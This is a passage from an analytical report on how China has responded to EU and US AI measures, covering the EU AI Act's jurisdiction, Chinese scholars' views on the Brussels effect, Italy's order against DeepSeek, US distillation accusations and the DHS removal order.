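The connection with the EU would be strong if the records concerned the model on sale there. The Initiative itself tells suppliers to obey the laws of the countries they serve. The connection would be weaker if the Commission also wanted records of models the developer had never offered in Europe.

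The Nuctech decision suggests that the breadth of the request would matter most under international law. The ministry's spokesperson said that the EU's demands "clearly violated" international law because they were broad and unnecessary, but named no treaty or rule. A request for a description of the training data and the results of particular safety tests would be fairly easy to defend, but one for every training log, the full source code and the engineers' emails would be a lot like the EU's demands in Nuctech.

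Harm would be the easiest test for Chinese officials to satisfy. It covers harm to a Chinese company's lawful interests as well as to national security, and training records can contain trade secrets and personal data. The fourth test, "other factors", could let officials consider almost anything, including China's relations with the EU.

If the ministry followed its own precedents, it would probably allow a narrow request about a product on the European market, but it might find a sweeping one improper. Even without a finding under Decree 835, the developer would have to check China's data security law, which applies separately. If the ministry did find the request improper, the developer could apply for an exemption, refuse the Commission's request and risk a penalty, or stop selling in the EU.

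China makes a similar demand in Article 19 of the Interim Measures, which requires providers to account for their training data and algorithms. If an American company served the Chinese public, much of that information would be in the United States.

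## How has China responded to EU and US measures that affect its AI developers?

The EU's AI Act, like China's Interim Measures, applies to foreign companies because of the market they serve. It became law in 2024 and reaches Chinese developers through Article 2. Wang and Qu (2026) explain the article in *欧盟《人工智能法》合规与风险防控研究报告*, a compliance report on a Shanghai government platform for companies expanding abroad. Article 2 covers a company if:

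- it places an AI system or a general-purpose model (one that can handle many kinds of task, such as the model behind a chatbot) on the EU market, wherever the company is established;
- it uses an AI system in its work and is established or located in the EU;
- it is outside the EU, but its system's output is used there.

A Chinese maker of smart-home devices with built-in AI falls under the first condition when it exports them to Europe. A Chinese online retailer's European subsidiary falls under the second if it uses AI in recruitment. The third, which has no counterpart in the Interim Measures, would cover a Chinese firm hired by a Frankfurt bank to score loan applicants on a system in Shenzhen. The firm has sold no software in Europe, but the Act applies because the bank uses the scores there. Wang and Qu say this condition covers output deliberately used in the EU, which should exclude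 a chatbot answer that happens to reach a European reader.

The Act bans a few uses of AI, such as inferring employees' emotions at work, and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" ones such as credit scoring. In 2026, the EU postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 at the earliest. General-purpose models have their own rules, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine their developers up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

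These model rules can apply to Chinese developers that publish their models for anyone to download, because releasing a model free of charge can still count as placing it on the EU market. A developer that uses a genuinely open licence is exempt from some duties, such as appointing a representative in the EU, but must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. It loses the exemption if its model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has taken more than 10²⁵ calculations.

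Wang and Qu, who work at a Shanghai law university, advise exporters to comply with EU rules. They say a company should list every system it sells or uses in Europe, work out its legal role for each and keep evidence of its decisions. If the EU bans a function, the company should disable it in the European version or reliably block it there. Prohibiting its use in the user agreement is not enough. A Chinese developer that markets a system under its own name keeps its legal obligations even if it sells through a European importer. Wang and Qu do not mention Decree 835, which was already in force.

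They also point out that the Act classifies AI by risk, use and the company's role, not by nationality. They found too little evidence to conclude that the EU would enforce the Act differently against Chinese companies. But they consider selective enforcement possible, because the EU has called China a "systemic rival" since 2019 and has a policy of reducing its dependence on China.

### Chinese scholars on the AI Act

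Scholars disagree about the Act, and much of their debate concerns the Brussels effect, the spread of EU rules abroad because companies adopt them to keep access to the EU market.

Su and Shen (2024), of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, assess whether the EU's AI rules will produce a "Brussels effect" in *欧盟人工智能治理方案会产生"布鲁塞尔效应"吗？*, written before the Act took effect. They use the legal scholar Anu Bradford's five conditions for the effect. The regulator needs a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules and a preference for strict ones. The rules must also apply to something that companies cannot move elsewhere, such as Europe's consumers, whereas a company can avoid a tax by registering in another country. Finally, it must be impractical or too expensive for companies to make a separate version for that market.

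Su and Shen think the EU does well on the first four. They cite its nearly $10 billion in fines on Google between 2017 and 2019 as proof that it can enforce its rules. They are much less sure of the fifth. Training a model is expensive, so a developer may prefer to build one that meets EU rules and sell it everywhere. But digital companies can split off their European business, and if a separate EU version becomes cheap to make, the Act will have little influence elsewhere. The EU's weakness in AI is another obstacle. In 2022, private investment in AI was $47.4 billion in the US and $13.4 billion in China. EU lawmakers brought general-purpose systems into the Act only after ChatGPT had become famous.

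Wang and Qu's advice suggests that the EU's AI Act may change Chinese developers' paperwork outside Europe more than their products. A developer can switch off a banned function for European users without retraining the model, so Chinese users might see no change. Risk management and technical documentation are easier to share between markets, and Wang and Qu tell companies they can reuse elsewhere what they build for the EU.

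*欧盟《人工智能法》的实施压力与规则外溢* (2026), an article in a journal of the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, is more sceptical about the Act as a model for other countries' laws. It argues that the Act is technically complex, overlaps with other EU laws and depends on cooperation between the EU and its member states. It also considers Europe's AI market relatively unattractive, whereas Su and Shen count the EU's huge number of consumers as a strength. The article recommends that China borrow particular tools, such as phased deadlines and regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials of new products), but not the Act's overall design.

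Su and Shen go further and want China to seek its own Brussels effect. They want a general AI law and strict rules for widely used applications, written so that companies cannot easily treat China as a separate market. Since they want China to use the EU's method, they hardly object to the method itself.

In *人工智能立法*, Xu and Zhang (2024), of Chongqing University of Posts and Telecommunications, call Article 2 of the EU AI Act "long-arm jurisdiction". They believe the Act's high standards and penalties are protectionist, meant to keep companies from other regions out of the EU market. They also warn that such a broad claim of jurisdiction may cause conflicts between legal systems and weaken international cooperation.

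Yet the law Xu and Zhang propose for China would in one respect reach further than Article 2, because it would apply to AI activity abroad that affects, or may affect, China's national interests, the public interest or individuals' lawful rights. A foreign developer could fall under it without selling anything in China or having its output used there. Xu and Zhang argue that without such a clause, companies could escape Chinese law by processing Chinese citizens' data on foreign servers. They describe the Interim Measures as limited to China's territory, but they overlook Article 20, which deals with services from abroad. They also wanted a mechanism to block other countries' long-arm jurisdiction, and Decree 835 has since created one.

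In *欧盟《人工智能法案》对北京市科技产业的影响及应对*, Jia and Li (2025), two economics scholars in Beijing, see the Act as consistent with recent Western trade measures against China and fear that its effects will add to those of chip export controls. They warn Beijing's city government about "new small yards" and "new high walls", a play on the American phrase "small yard, high fence" for tight controls on a few key technologies. They suggest that companies prioritize Asia-Pacific markets such as Southeast Asia, Japan and South Korea.

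Jia and Li's main example is facial recognition. They expect the Act to hurt Chinese companies such as SenseTime, but they overstate the ban. They write that AI could no longer recognise faces in public places in the EU, whereas Wang and Qu explain that the Act bans real-time identification in public for law enforcement, with exceptions such as searching for particular victims. The ban also applies to European suppliers. Jia and Li argue more convincingly that a general rule can hurt Chinese companies more if they specialise in the product it restricts. Even so, they suggest that Beijing follow the EU in setting requirements by a model's computing power.

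### Italy's order against DeepSeek

The Chinese AI developer DeepSeek had already disputed the reach of EU law in Italy. The Italian data protection authority, the Garante, asked the company what personal data it collected and where it stored the data. According to the Garante's announcement, the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot declared that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante considered the reply completely inadequate, and on 30 January 2025 it ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data.

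The order rested on the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, which covers companies outside the EU that offer services to people there. Italians had been able to download DeepSeek's app until that week, so the company's claim that it did not operate in Italy was weak. The claim was also hard to reconcile with the Global AI Governance Initiative, in which China tells suppliers to obey the laws of the countries they serve. But the claim was DeepSeek's own and is not evidence of what Beijing thought.

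The Garante's order against DeepSeek did not single out Chinese suppliers, since the regulator had also temporarily restricted ChatGPT on privacy grounds in 2023. Australia's decision in February 2025 to remove DeepSeek from government devices came much closer to doing so. Afterwards, China's Foreign Ministry objected to the politicisation of trade and technology and denied that the government would ever require companies to collect or store data illegally. This denial addresses the fear of Chinese spying, but not the Garante's questions about what DeepSeek itself did with its users' data.

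### The US accusations over distillation

In 2026 the dispute with the United States turned to distillation, in which a developer sends a strong model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This can be far cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch.

In April the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to distil American models. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said the campaigns let foreign companies release models that seemed to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He added that distillation could strip out safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic had already accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling their models on a large scale.

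By July, senior US officials were threatening investigations and possible sanctions over the theft of American intellectual property, according to Global Times' *China slams US' planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). MOFCOM replied on 27 July that the threats had no factual or legal basis and amounted to "AI hegemony". Its spokesperson said that leading Chinese and American models had come out at about the same time, which would leave little time for copying. The spokesperson added that many US companies had distilled Chinese models, and cited nearly 200 American startups that had asked Washington not to cut off their access to open Chinese models.

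The US government made its accusations more specific on 8 September, in a joint advisory from the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) since at least late 2024. The targets included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the activity.

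MOFCOM answered the next day. According to *China firmly opposes US groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (Xiang, 2026), the ministry called distillation a neutral and common technique, accused Washington of double standards and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the US used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

The two governments agree that distillation can be legitimate. According to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*, the US agencies accept it as a useful research technique but object to the systematic extraction of restricted, proprietary capabilities. MOFCOM's comparison with American companies does not account for this distinction. A US company that distils an openly released Chinese model may be using it as its licence allows, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland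 China. The release dates are a better argument, but they do not rule out that a Chinese developer trained on an earlier American model.

The advisory is a warning and imposes no penalties. Sanctions would raise a harder question of jurisdiction, because the US would be punishing Chinese companies for how they trained models in China. Washington could reply that the Chinese companies sent their queries to American companies' services and that the harm was in the United States. On that view the US connection is fairly strong, but Beijing would be very unlikely to accept Washington's judgment on this.

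### The October order on DeepSeek

On 24 July 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered civilian federal agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. It published the order on 20 October. The order applies to DeepSeek, its affiliates and other companies' products built on DeepSeek's technology, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), which quotes the official notice. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) describes the order more broadly, as covering AI from "Chinese companies".

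DHS gave security reasons for the order: DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the law gives the government extensive access to private companies' infrastructure, so the Chinese government may be able to obtain sensitive information that officials type into the chatbot. DHS added that the models might contain malware and that researchers had found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app. It did not cite the September advisory on distillation in the order.

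The data argument is strong for DeepSeek's own app. The order also covers American products that run a downloaded DeepSeek model on American servers. The argument is weaker for these, because users' questions need not go to China, so DHS has to rely more on flaws in the model. DHS says only that the models "may" contain malware.

DHS issued the order under a 2018 law on federal supply chain security, and it restricts what US agencies may buy and run. It does not require DeepSeek to change its models, hand over data or pay a fine. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that private computers and personal use are unaffected. Agencies can ask CISA for an exception if, for example, they need a product for a critical task.

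Such a rule can still affect companies abroad. An Indian software company that wants to sell to a US agency may have to remove DeepSeek from its product, but it could keep DeepSeek in the version it sells to other customers. The rule would be extraterritorial if it forbade the Indian company to use DeepSeek in India, or penalised DeepSeek for its conduct in China.

MOFCOM replied on the day of publication. According to Xinhua, its spokesperson called the measure discriminatory, accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" and demanded that it revoke the measure. The spokesperson did not call it long-arm jurisdiction, which is a separate objection. The charge of discrimination has some basis, since DHS's case rests largely on DeepSeek's nationality: the concern about Chinese law would apply to any company with servers in China. But DHS named only DeepSeek, after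 a review, and left out other Chinese developers such as Alibaba and Moonshot AI.

### Do Chinese officials object less to general rules?

In the same October statement, MOFCOM's spokesperson said Chinese AI companies obey the laws of the countries where they operate. The ministry thus accepted host countries' rules in principle while attacking a measure against a Chinese supplier. Publishing Wang and Qu's report on a government platform is also more consistent with accepting the AI Act than with resisting it.

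China's complaint about the EU's draft Cybersecurity Act fits the same pattern. The Commission's proposal of January 2026 would let the EU restrict technology suppliers from countries it considers a security concern. Beijing objects to the draft's "non-technical" criteria, under which a supplier could lose business because of its home country even if its equipment had no known faults. This objection implies that Beijing would find a technical test for all suppliers more acceptable.

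China's response to the EU's Foreign Subsidies Regulation is evidence against the pattern. The regulation applies to subsidies from any government outside the EU, yet in the Nuctech case the Chinese justice ministry's spokesperson called it discriminatory and protectionist. Chinese officials evidently also consider whom a general rule affects in practice. Some Chinese scholars distrust general rules for similar reasons, as Xu and Zhang's and Jia and Li's criticisms of the AI Act show.

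Distillation is harder to classify because a ban on extracting capabilities from closed models could apply to companies from every country, but the US agencies put "China-Based" in the title of their advisory and named only Chinese companies. In alleging double standards, MOFCOM is complaining about selective treatment, but its defence of distillation as normal practice would also be an argument against a general ban.

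Beijing may also have shown restraint over the AI Act simply because the high-risk rules do not apply yet and the Commission has been able to fine model developers only since August 2026. Chinese officials criticised the Foreign Subsidies Regulation after the raids on Nuctech, and they might react similarly if the Commission fined DeepSeek or Alibaba under the AI Act.
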